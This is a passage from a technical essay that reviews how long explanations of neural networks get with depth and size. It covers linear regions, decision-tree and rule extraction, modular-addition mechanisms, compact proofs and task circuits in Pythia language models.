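With 1,023 units, the one-layer network has more than 3,000 parameters. Letting it approximate the function instead of matching it exactly doesn't make it much smaller. Matus Telgarsky introduced this argument for depth in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015). *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that Telgarsky constructed functions that a shallow network needs exponentially many units even to approximate. So in this example the deeper network is much smaller, although both networks have the same list of pieces.

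The list is a poor explanation of the deep network, because 1,024 formulas take up more space than 61 parameters. "Apply t ten times" is equally exact and fits on one line. For 20 layers, only the number changes. The explanation therefore grows exponentially with depth in a language that only allows listing pieces, but hardly at all in one that allows naming a function and repeating it. The one-line version works only because all the layers do the same thing. If the ten layers had unrelated weights, there might be no exact description much shorter than the 61 numbers.

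### How many regions a network can have

The tent map has one input. For networks with more inputs, Montúfar and colleagues give an upper bound of 2^N linear regions, where N is the number of hidden units. Each region corresponds to a pattern of units that are on or off, and N units have 2^N such patterns.

They also proved that well-chosen weights can produce a very large number of regions. With L layers of n units, and n₀ inputs where n₀ is at most n, the maximum is at least

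⌊n/n₀⌋^(n₀(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. Take 96 units and two inputs. In three layers of 32, the units can produce at least 16⁴ × 529 regions, or about 35 million. In a single layer, each unit draws one straight line across the plane, and 96 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 regions.

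Depth doesn't always raise the maximum number of regions. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) proved that when there are at least as many inputs as units, a single layer can produce more regions than the same units split across several layers. For images of 784 pixels, a single layer of 22 units can have 2²² regions, or about 4.2 million, while two layers of 11 units always have fewer. Once a narrow layer has reduced the input to a few numbers, later layers can't divide the input space along any other directions. Serra and colleagues also counted the exact number of regions in small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, each with 22 units split between two hidden layers. The counts varied with the widths of the two layers roughly as the bound predicts.

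### How many regions training produces

These are maximum values over all possible weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, looked at how many regions networks usually have. They counted activation regions, on each of which the pattern of on and off units stays the same. A network has at least as many of these as linear regions, and usually about the same number. For random starting weights, they proved that the average number per unit volume of input space is at most

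(TN)^n₀ / n₀!

if there are at least as many units as inputs. N is again the number of units and n₀ the number of inputs, while T is a constant that depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how spread out their biases are. For the total number, a rougher argument gives N^n₀/n₀!. With 96 units and two inputs, that is 96²/2 = 4,608, almost the same as the maximum for a single layer and about 7,500 times less than three layers can achieve.

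The formula doesn't contain the number of layers. A unit in a deep layer can create many boundaries only if its input crosses the unit's threshold many times. This requires either wide swings in the input or a threshold at exactly the right level within a small swing. Hanin and Rolnick consider either condition unlikely at the start of training and difficult to learn. The tent network depends on precise thresholds, and its slopes double with every layer, reaching 1,024 after ten layers. For a network with 20 units and one input, the formula predicts about 20 pieces, compared with the tent network's 1,024.

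*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network by a norm that reflects the size of its weights, rather than by its number of units. Any network that represents the tent map repeated L times has a norm of at least (2^L − 1)2^L, whatever its depth. For ten repetitions that is over a million, so by this measure depth brings little or no benefit.

The proof doesn't guarantee that T stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick tested whether it does. They trained networks of various shapes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted the regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space. The counts started at about N²/2, fell slightly and then recovered.

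They then tried to increase the number of regions by training networks to memorize random labels, a task that more regions should make easier. A network with three layers of 32 units had to memorize up to thousands of random points in the plane. The number of regions rose by only a small factor as the network memorized more, until the task became too hard and training failed. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the starting weights made little difference.

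According to these results, adding units lengthens the list of regions, but rearranging the same units into more layers typically doesn't. Doubling the number of units makes the list about four times as long with two inputs, and about eight times as long with three. With 784 pixels as inputs, the number of regions is enormous even for small networks. When a network has fewer units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2^N for N units, which is also the theoretical maximum. Their counts for MNIST are manageable because they counted regions only on two-dimensional slices of the input space.

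More recent measurements also come from small networks. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counted the regions of trained networks exactly, including networks with three layers of 32 units that had learned random labels. It reports that the networks made less use of regions as the task became more complex, a result even further from exponential growth than Hanin and Rolnick's. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) plotted every region of small two-layer and five-layer networks. On two of the test functions, the regions of both networks resembled the patterns in the data, but the five-layer network's regions matched them in more detail. The paper suggests that deeper networks may be better at placing region boundaries where they are useful.

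The number of regions can also change a lot while the architecture stays the same. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) followed networks that fit their training data early but generalize to new data only much later. It used a complexity measure that equals the number of linear regions in simple examples. The measure kept falling after the training error reached zero, and was lowest when the network generalized. According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), theory doesn't yet explain such changes well, even for shallow networks.

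Counting the linear regions of larger networks exactly is infeasible. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) compares six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region that researchers use and proves that counting is #P-hard under all of them, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. For networks with two or more hidden layers, even approximating the number is NP-hard under most of the definitions. No efficient method is known for either problem.

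### The same network as a decision tree

A tree organizes the regions more conveniently than a list. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, argued that neural networks are exactly equivalent to decision trees, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proved this for feedforward ReLU networks. Each test in the tree checks whether a certain unit is on. A first-layer unit is on when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. Once the tests have determined which first-layer units are on, the input to a second-layer unit is also a weighted sum of the original inputs, with weights that depend on the branch. Each leaf contains the linear formula for its region.

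The decision tree for the tent map applied twice first tests whether x is above ½, then compares x with ¼ or ¾, depending on the first answer. Each of its four leaves contains one of the four formulas. Applying the map ten times requires a tree with 1,024 leaves, but any single input passes through only ten tests. Each added layer doubles the global explanation but adds only one test to the local one.

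For a network with many inputs, even one path through the tree can be longer than the network. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, three layers of 32 units and ten outputs has 27,562 parameters. A full path through its tree has 96 tests, one for each unit. Written in terms of pixels, each test has 784 weights and a threshold, so the path contains 75,360 numbers. The network is shorter because it calculates the first layer once and reuses the results, whereas every test in the tree is written out in terms of the input.

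In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) exploited this reuse to design networks in which M units represent a decision tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share parameters. Trees trained this way classified molecules more accurately than trees trained by other methods. Exact equivalence to a tree therefore doesn't guarantee a readable explanation, and may only show how much the network compresses the tree.

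### Rules from trained networks

Researchers have long tried to turn networks into rules that people can read. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts lists of rules whose predictions always match the network's. In the paper's example, a network with two hidden units and 15 parameters predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its color and size. The algorithm reduces this network to two rules: the tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or if it is red and big.

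They also extracted rules from networks trained on four public datasets. All four networks had hidden layers of six and three units, and differed only in the number of inputs. The parameter counts below follow from those layers and the number of categories in each dataset:

| Dataset | Parameters | Rules in the exact list | Rules that apply to any training example | Agreement of the shorter list with the network |
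|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 277 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 199 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admission | 193 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Car quality | 157 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

The contraception and nursery networks have almost the same number of parameters, but one takes seven times as many rules to describe as the other. On the income data, the list can be much shorter if it doesn't have to match exactly, since 4% of the rules are enough to agree with the network on 99.2% of the test examples. Most of the other rules cover combinations of inputs that never occurred in training.

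These numbers aren't the smallest possible. The algorithm considers the inputs in a fixed order, and Lal and Mithal acknowledge that this often splits one rule into several narrower ones. They also list rules only for positive answers, so a network that answers yes more often may have a longer list.

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) extracted rules from one layer at a time. Each rule has the form "this unit is on if at least M of these N units in the layer before are on". They searched for the best trade-off between a rule's error and its complexity. They based complexity on the rule's length when written with only "and" and "or". In image classifiers with four layers, the last layer often had very simple rules, and 3 of its 128 input units could be enough for over 99% accuracy. The layer just before it was the hardest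 to explain, and no rule in their search described it well, however complex.

In the ReLU network, the last layer was not the hardest to describe with rules, so depth alone did not determine the rules' complexity. Training and the type of unit also mattered, as Odense and d'Avila Garcez found by comparing three networks with the same number of layers and units. When they replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, they could simplify the rules for the first three layers much further without adding much error. When they first trained the lower layers to reconstruct images, and only then trained the last layer to classify them, they found no accurate rules for the last layer. Their search was heuristic, so better rules may exist.

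Networks can also be trained to have short explanations. Lal and Mithal describe tree regularization, a method proposed by Mike Wu and colleagues in 2018, which adds a penalty during training to favor networks that a small decision tree can approximate. Because the penalty changes the weights but not the architecture, two networks with identical layers can have trees of very different sizes, depending on the penalty's strength. Lal and Mithal suggest the technique could also reduce the number of rules their own algorithm extracts.

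### Sufficient reasons and very long formulas

Many people need only a reason for one decision, not an explanation of the whole network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a subset of an input's features that guarantees the decision whatever the values of the other features. In the tomato network, "small" is a sufficient reason for "not ripe", because no small tomato is ripe, whatever its color. For a big red tomato, the smallest sufficient reason is "red and big".

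A sufficient reason can't have more features than the input, because the complete input is always a sufficient reason. A sufficient reason for a 784-pixel image has at most 784 pixels, whether the network has two layers or 200. Depth can still change how many of those pixels are necessary. For example, the only sufficient reason for the ten-bit parity function is all ten bits.

The limit disappears when the explanation can be any logical formula. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding formulas about the inputs that guarantee the network's decision. Suppose a network classifies an image as a 4. The method gives a logic solver two statements: that the pixels have exactly the values in this image, and that the network's answer isn't 4. The solver proves that these contradict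 each other. A technique called Craig interpolation then uses the proof to find a weaker condition on the pixels that still contradicts the second statement, so every image that meets this condition is guaranteed to get the answer 4.

Such a formula can describe relationships between inputs, such as one pixel being at least twice as bright as another, and can cover many more images than an explanation that limits each pixel separately. But Kolárik and colleagues report that their explanations take up to tens or hundreds of megabytes each, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX, a leading tool that treats inputs separately. The largest of their networks with 50 units per layer has about 190,000 parameters, which take up less than one megabyte at four bytes each. The formula for a single decision can therefore take up over a hundred times as much space as the network.

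In an appendix, Kolárik and colleagues plot the size of the explanations against the depth of the networks, which had up to 14 hidden layers. They don't claim a trend, only that the size depends on the model and the input. The size also depends on the method. One version lets the solver treat every unit as either on or off, while another fixes each unit in the state it has for the input being explained. On images, the first version produced larger formulas. In tests on networks that predict heart attack risk, the second version's formulas covered everything the first's did, and sometimes more, so a longer formula isn't necessarily more general.

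Kolárik and colleagues also visualized explanations for three MNIST digits by showing how much darker the pixels could get without changing the decision. The results looked similar for networks with one layer and with four. However, this comparison used only three images and looked at what the explanations cover, not how long they are.

All these formulas are also too long for anyone to read. Kolárik and colleagues treat them as input for software, and needed only a few seconds to turn one into a picture. A program can work with a 100-megabyte formula if it can answer questions about the formula quickly.

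### When finding the answer gets harder

Barceló and colleagues give the clearest theoretical argument that deeper networks are less interpretable, but they measure how hard it is to answer questions about a network, not how long the answers are. One such question is how few input features could be changed to get a different decision. In their example, a journal's software has rejected a paper, and the paper's author wants to know the smallest revision that would get it accepted. They consider only features that are 0 or 1, and ask whether changing at most k of them is enough to change the decision.

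For decision trees, an algorithm can answer this question in polynomial time, so the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the tree. For ReLU networks the question is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. It is already NP-complete for networks with only a few layers, so this result doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones.

To find a difference, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, which treats k separately from the size of the network. Some NP-complete problems become manageable when k is small. For example, finding k points in a graph that touch all its edges takes time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph. For other problems, such as finding k points that are all connected to each other, researchers believe no comparable shortcut exists. The theory sorts these harder problems into levels.

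Barceló and colleagues proved that for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the question about changing features is at least as hard as any problem on level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. With t = 1, the question for 6-layer networks belongs to level 10. With t = 11, the question for 36-layer networks is at least as hard as any problem on level 11. If each level is harder than the one below, as complexity theorists generally assume of such hierarchies but haven't proved, the question is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6, and in general for 9t + 27 layers than for 3t + 3.

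The theorem applies only when the gap in depth is large, so it doesn't show that 12 layers are harder to analyze than 6. It also covers only this one question, and only networks whose weights have a limited number of digits. Most importantly, it is a worst-case result. Some deep networks must be hard to analyze, but the ones that training produces may be easier, just as they have far fewer linear regions than they could.

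The theorem also doesn't imply that deeper networks have longer explanations. For both a 6-layer and a 36-layer network, the answer is yes or no, and a yes comes with a list of at most k features to change. Barceló and colleagues' results for decision trees show that an explanation can be hard to find without being long. The tests on the path to a leaf are a sufficient reason for the decision, and anyone can read them off the tree. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, although it is never longer than that path.

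## Networks that learn modular addition

The rules and formulas in the previous section describe what a network outputs for each input. For some small networks, researchers have also worked out the algorithm that produces the outputs. They have studied modular addition in particular detail. In this task, the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and has to give the remainder of a + b after division by n. Hours on a 12-hour clock add this way, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

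Modular addition can be described in one line, and mathematicians have understood it for centuries. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a larger network finds a more complicated way to do a simple task, but not whether larger networks learn more complicated things.

### Waves that agree on the answer

Trained networks solve the task by placing the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency f, the number a has the angle 2πfa/n. With frequency 1, the numbers go around the circle once, like the hours on a clock face. With frequency 15, they go around 15 times. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn makes no difference, just as adding n makes no difference to the remainder. Each possible answer c gets a score of

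cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One frequency is enough to rank the correct answer first, but only by a small margin. For n = 59, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994. Several frequencies give a much larger lead, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a trained network that uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 for n = 59. If all four count equally, the correct answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores 1.89. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "majority vote" among waves.

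The number of distinct frequencies is a natural measure of the explanation's size, since each frequency adds a circle to it. At whole numbers, a cosine with frequency f has the same values as one with frequency n − f, so there are only about n/2 distinct frequencies, or 29 for n = 59.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers on this task. They argue that all these networks use one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to that theorem, if n is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, then any whole number below n is determined by its remainders after division by each factor.

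When n = 15, the correct answer to 9 + 10 is 4. Dividing the sum, 19, by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, which narrows the answer to 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. Dividing 19 by 5 leaves 4, which narrows it to 4, 9 or 14. Only 4 is on both lists. A cosine with frequency 5 peaks at exactly the numbers on the first list, and one with frequency 3 peaks at exactly those on the second, so two frequencies are enough to carry out the method exactly.

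A prime number such as 59 can't be split this way. But a wave with frequency 15 still peaks at roughly every fourth number, because 59/15 is about 3.93. McCracken and colleagues call the set of numbers at these peaks an approximate coset (a coset is an exact set, like the two lists above). Several overlapping approximate cosets single out the answer almost as well as exact ones do.

The argument assumes that each neuron is "simple", meaning that it has one frequency f and two shifts, s and t. Its input is

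cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

and, after the ReLU, its output weight for each answer c is proportional to cos(2πf(c − s − t)/n). The neuron is most active when a is near s and b is near t, counting in steps along its own circle, and it then raises the scores of answers near s + t. *interpreting modular addition in mlps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such neurons as calculating approximate remainders. One might respond when a leaves a remainder of about 1 after division by 5 and b leaves about 2, which means that the answer leaves about 3. Neurons with the same frequency and different shifts together produce the score for that frequency.

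McCracken and colleagues tested the assumption by replacing the neurons in trained networks with fitted waves. In MLPs, they could do this in every layer and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers, simple waves in a and b fitted only the first layer well. Later layers also needed waves in a + b, so each neuron in those layers needs a longer explanation.

For both n = 91, which is 7 × 13, and the prime n = 89, every frequency was about equally common across 100,000 random seeds, so the networks showed no bias toward frequencies that divide n. For n = 66, however, all the architectures were biased toward frequencies that give exact cosets, and some of these frequencies needed fewer neurons.

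Earlier researchers had reported that networks learn different algorithms for this task. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) described one, later named the Clock, in which a transformer adds the two angles. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) described another, the Pizza, in which the network averages the two points on the circle. If small networks trained on identical data really learned unrelated algorithms, explaining one would do little to help explain another.

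Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures for n = 59, including the transformers behind both descriptions. In the examples they plotted from both transformers, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the first-layer inputs for one frequency, and the points formed the same disc. Only an MLP that receives the two embedded numbers side by side needed four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of that MLP's four-dimensional shape. They conclude that the Clock as originally described is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

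Whether this counts as one algorithm depends on the level of detail. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that one programmer writes with a queue and another with a linked list. One explanation is enough to describe the general method of both programs, but describing their details takes two.

### Fewer frequencies in larger networks

How many frequencies a network learns depends partly on how its input encodes the numbers. A one-hot input is a list of n digits, all 0 except a single 1 that marks the number. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, networks learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that the neurons in such networks spread evenly over the frequencies. In its example with n = 15 and 1,024 neurons, every frequency had nearly the same number of neurons.

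McCracken and colleagues found two changes that each reduce the number sharply. One is to add a second hidden layer. The other is to add a trainable embedding, a table that converts each number into a list of 128 adjustable values before the hidden layer. These are the counts for different architectures:

| Network | n | Distinct frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, one-hot inputs, one hidden layer | 59 to 66 | about 29 to 33 |
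| MLP, one-hot inputs, two to four hidden layers | 59 to 66 | far fewer |
| MLP, embedding, one hidden layer | 89 and 91 | about 4.5 |
| Transformer with constant attention, one layer (Yip and colleagues) | 59 | 3 to 5 in most of 151 models |

Other studies of one-layer networks with embeddings had found between 3 and 7.

Both changes make the network larger. For n = 59 and 1,024 neurons per layer, the network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs has about 181,000 weights. Using an embedding raises this to about 330,000, and adding a second hidden layer instead raises it to about 1.2 million. By this measure of length, the smallest of the three networks has the longest explanation.

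A second hidden layer adds another ReLU step, which lets the network compute new functions, but an embedding only adds a weighted sum in front of another weighted sum, and the two are equivalent to a single weighted sum. For n = 59, the one-layer networks with and without an embedding can compute exactly the same functions, so the embedding can only change which of those functions training finds. McCracken and colleagues don't know why the number of frequencies drops with either change. There is no evidence that the cause is the same, or that depth would have this effect on other tasks.

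Further increases in size had smaller effects in the same direction. Each added layer slightly reduced the number of frequencies under almost all the training settings McCracken and colleagues tried, and the deeper networks also made better predictions. They suggest that later layers repeat the first layer's calculation and so correct its errors, which would let a deep network work with fewer frequencies. Widening a single layer from 128 neurons to about 8,000 also reduced the number of frequencies, although they don't fully understand how training settings affect that number.

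Wider layers also made individual neurons simpler. In networks with 512 neurons, many neurons had a weak second frequency as well as their main one. As the width increased to about 16,000, a single wave fitted the neurons better and better. The view that spare capacity leads to cleaner solutions would predict this trend. The evidence comes from 500 trained networks of each architecture and width.

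### How many frequencies are enough

In networks with few frequencies, the number of frequencies grows roughly like the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues measured this in MLPs for n up to 4,999 and in transformers for n up to 4,013, and logarithmic curves fitted the results closely. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that the curves for the Clock and Pizza transformers are nearly identical.

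The MLPs had 8n hidden neurons, so the weights from the hidden layer to the outputs alone number 8n². That is about 28,000 for n = 59 and 200 million for n = 4,999, while the natural logarithm of n only doubles, from 4.1 to 8.5. The parameter count grew by thousands of times more than the explanation did, even though the task also grew. The comparison of one-hot networks with different depths covered only n = 59 to 66, a range too narrow to show how their counts grow.

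A theorem in the same paper explains why a logarithmic number is enough. It assumes that a network picks m frequencies at random and gives them equal weight, so that the correct answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Suppose we want at least an even chance that the lead is more than half the maximum score, so ρ and δ are both 0.5. Then ln(2 − 2ρ) is ln 1 = 0, and the denominator is ln(2π) − 1, or about 0.838. For n = 113, the numerator is 2 × 4.727 = 9.455, and the quotient is 11.3, so 12 frequencies are enough. The table also shows a less demanding case, in which a lead of about 16% is enough and the condition reduces to m > ln n:

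| n | All frequencies | Enough for a lead of 50% | Enough for a lead of 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 29 | 10 | 5 |
| 113 | 56 | 12 | 5 |
| 1,009 | 504 | 17 | 7 |
| 4,999 | 2,499 | 21 | 9 |

Doubling n doubles the number of available frequencies but adds fewer than two to the number required for a 50% lead. This is because each added frequency makes any particular wrong answer less likely to score well on all of them, so when the number of wrong answers doubles, the number of frequencies required grows only by a constant.

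The proof uses approximations, and McCracken and colleagues describe its prediction as a heuristic. Trained networks can also do better than they would with randomly chosen frequencies. The four frequencies in the network that Yip and colleagues studied would give a lead of 53% if they counted equally, while the theorem requires ten frequencies to make a lead of 50% likely. One reason may be that networks tend to avoid frequencies that interfere with each other. For n = 91, networks that had learned frequency 7 were less likely to learn frequency 14.

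The theorem doesn't explain why training stops at a logarithmic number of frequencies, since a network can be accurate with anywhere from one to n/2. Using all n/2 gives the largest possible margin between right and wrong answers, and networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer do learn them all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that when n is an odd prime, a wide enough ReLU network with one hidden layer can solve the task with any choice of frequencies, even a single one. McCracken and colleagues found that networks rarely learn single-frequency solutions, which have very small margins.

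### What the frequency count leaves out

The frequency count measures the number of entities in the explanation, which is only one of the measures of simplicity that Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish. Comparing description lengths instead can reverse the ranking. "It uses every frequency" fully specifies the one-hot network's frequencies. For a network that uses 4 of the 29, the description must identify one of 23,751 possible sets, which takes about 15 bits. A full description would also include the neurons, and how many neurons a network needs for each frequency is an open question, according to McCracken and colleagues.

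In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) show how much the number of neurons used for the same algorithm can vary. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons for n = 31, and changed only the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. Every rule that led to good performance on new pairs of numbers produced the same circle-based algorithm. They calculated how many neurons in the first hidden layer were effectively in use from the neurons' outgoing weights. This number was about 154 with standard training and 254 when every neuron received a learning signal of equal strength. Accuracy on new pairs was slightly lower with the equal signals, at 97.6% compared with 99.8%.

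With 2,048 neurons per layer, the figures were 332 and 2,046. Making the layer eight times as wide about doubled the number of neurons in use under the first rule and multiplied it by eight under the second. A list of the neurons involved can grow with the network even when the algorithm doesn't.

A very faithful explanation also has to include weaker frequencies. The Pizza method works poorly when a and b are on opposite sides of a circle, because their average is at the center and gives almost no information about the answer. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also have a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which compensates for this weakness. In their main network, the Pizza formula alone explained 86% of the variation in the output scores, while a formula without the weakness explained 98%. The four main frequencies therefore don't fully explain that network.

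### The length of a proof

A compact proof turns an explanation of a network into a guarantee about its performance. The number of computing steps in the proof is a stricter measure of the explanation's size. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced this measure on a simpler task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The study used 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 parameters. The explanation is short. The head attends most to the largest number, about 3.4 times as much as to the number just below it, and copies it to the output.

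The cost of a proof depends on how much of this explanation it uses. Here v is the number of possible values (64), k the number of inputs (4) and d the size of the model's internal lists of numbers (32):

| Proof | Cost grows like | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | v^(k+1) × k × d | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's paths separately | v³ × k² | 34 million | 95.3% |
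| Also use how attention and copying work | v² × (k² + d) | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof checks all 16.8 million possible inputs. The second checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because the paths' contributions are added together. The third, which also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, is about 67 million times shorter than the first.

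These models had no MLP layers, which are harder to compress because of the ReLU. Yip and colleagues studied transformers with MLP layers, trained on modular addition for n = 59. Without any insight into the MLP layer, one has to run it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, so the number of steps is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of inputs. With 512 neurons and 128 values per position, this is about 228 million steps, ignoring constant factors. They aimed for a number of steps proportional to the parameters plus the inputs, or about 69,000.

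The layer approximates an integral. For each frequency, the neurons' shifts are spread roughly evenly around the circle, and each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. The total area under the curve is proportional to cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), the score the network needs to compute. A proof can therefore use the positions and widths of the rectangles to bound the approximation error for all inputs at once.

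The bound is loose. Across the network's four frequencies, the actual error was between 3% and 5%, but the proof guaranteed only upper limits of 48% to 70%. The approach worked best on networks whose neurons had matching input and output frequencies. Every neuron met this condition in 100 of the 151 networks, and among those the error was below 10% in 82% of cases.

The statement that the layer approximates an integral is the same length for any number of neurons. It also becomes more accurate in a wider layer if the shifts stay evenly spaced, because the rectangles are thinner. With this approximation, the length of a proof about a particular network is no longer multiplied by the number of inputs, but it still grows in proportion to the parameter count because the proof has to take every weight into account.

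Greater depth may also require a longer explanation. A proof must allow for the worst case in any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, and small unexplained errors can combine. In the study of the largest-number task, approximating four matrices separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The study suggests that there may often be no short explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, guarantees for deeper networks would need longer proofs even when the algorithm is simple, but the study tested only one-layer networks.

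## Circuits in language models of different sizes

Researchers usually explain a language model one task at a time, by looking for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that can do the task at a stated accuracy. Many have looked for circuits for the same few tasks in different models, so circuits allow some of the most direct comparisons between small and large language models.

### Finding the circuit for one task

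The standard example is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does it. They describe the algorithm in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
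2. Remove any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

Different types of head carry out these steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this to turn the name-mover heads' attention away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including backup name movers, which copy the name mainly when the regular name movers are switched off.

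The size of this explanation can be measured by its algorithm, which takes three lines, or by its list of components, which has 26 entries. Another model could have twice as many heads of each type and still use the same algorithm.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output by hand, which is slow. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used an automatic method. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge connects two nodes if the second can read what the first added to the residual stream. The method then finds the circuit in three stages:

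1. **Score the edges.** The researcher pairs each sentence with a corrupted one, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should continue with "John". An edge matters if sending the corrupted sentence's signal along it makes the model favor "Mary" less. Testing every edge separately would take too long, so the method estimates all the effects at once from gradients.
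2. **Keep the strongest.** It keeps the k edges with the largest effects and sends the corrupted signal along all the others.
3. **Search for the smallest k.** If the remaining circuit retains at least 80% of the full model's performance, the method tries a smaller k, and otherwise a larger one.

In a model with 80,000 edges, the search starts with a range of 1 to 4,000 edges (5% of the total). Each trial halves the range, so the search takes about 12 trials. It finds the smallest circuit for this ranking of edges, but a different ranking might give a smaller one.

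The rule for choosing a circuit's size can change the answer a lot. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) first gave every task a circuit with 2.5% of the edges of Qwen3-8B, then looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85. It concludes that the fixed-size circuits for two spelling tasks probably contained edges those tasks didn't need. A fixed percentage would also automatically make circuits grow with the model, so of the two rules, only the faithfulness threshold is useful for comparing circuit sizes across models.

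### More heads for the same algorithm

Tigges and colleagues applied their method to the Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of language models trained on the same data, with saved copies from many points in training. They counted the nodes in each circuit, averaged the counts over training, and correlated the averages with model size:

| Task | Example | Expected continuation | Correlation with model size |
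|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | 0.72 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are | 0.72 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number above 32 | 0.9 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he | 0.6 |

Larger models tended to have larger circuits, but these correlations are limited evidence because Pythia has only six models in this range. With six data points, unrelated quantities have a correlation of at least 0.72 in either direction about one time in ten, and of at least 0.6 about one time in five. Only the 0.9 would be unusual if circuit size and model size were unrelated. All four correlations are positive, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they aren't independent because they come from the same six models.

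A correlation also doesn't measure how fast circuits grow. If the six circuits had 50, 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55 nodes, the correlation with parameter count would be 0.93, even though the largest circuit would be only 10% larger than the smallest.

The averages also include early points in training when the models couldn't yet do the tasks, and Tigges and colleagues say that circuits from those points generally aren't meaningful. The smallest model never learned the indirect-object task, but the correlation still includes its circuit, which is the smallest of the six.

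The study also tested whether the models use the same algorithm to identify indirect objects, by measuring how much of the total effect at each step of the algorithm came from attention heads of the expected type. The share was above 70% for the last step in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and generally above 50% for the earlier steps. These shares stayed fairly stable during training, even when individual heads lost their roles and others took over. The circuits differed slightly between models. For example, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads and relied on another type instead.

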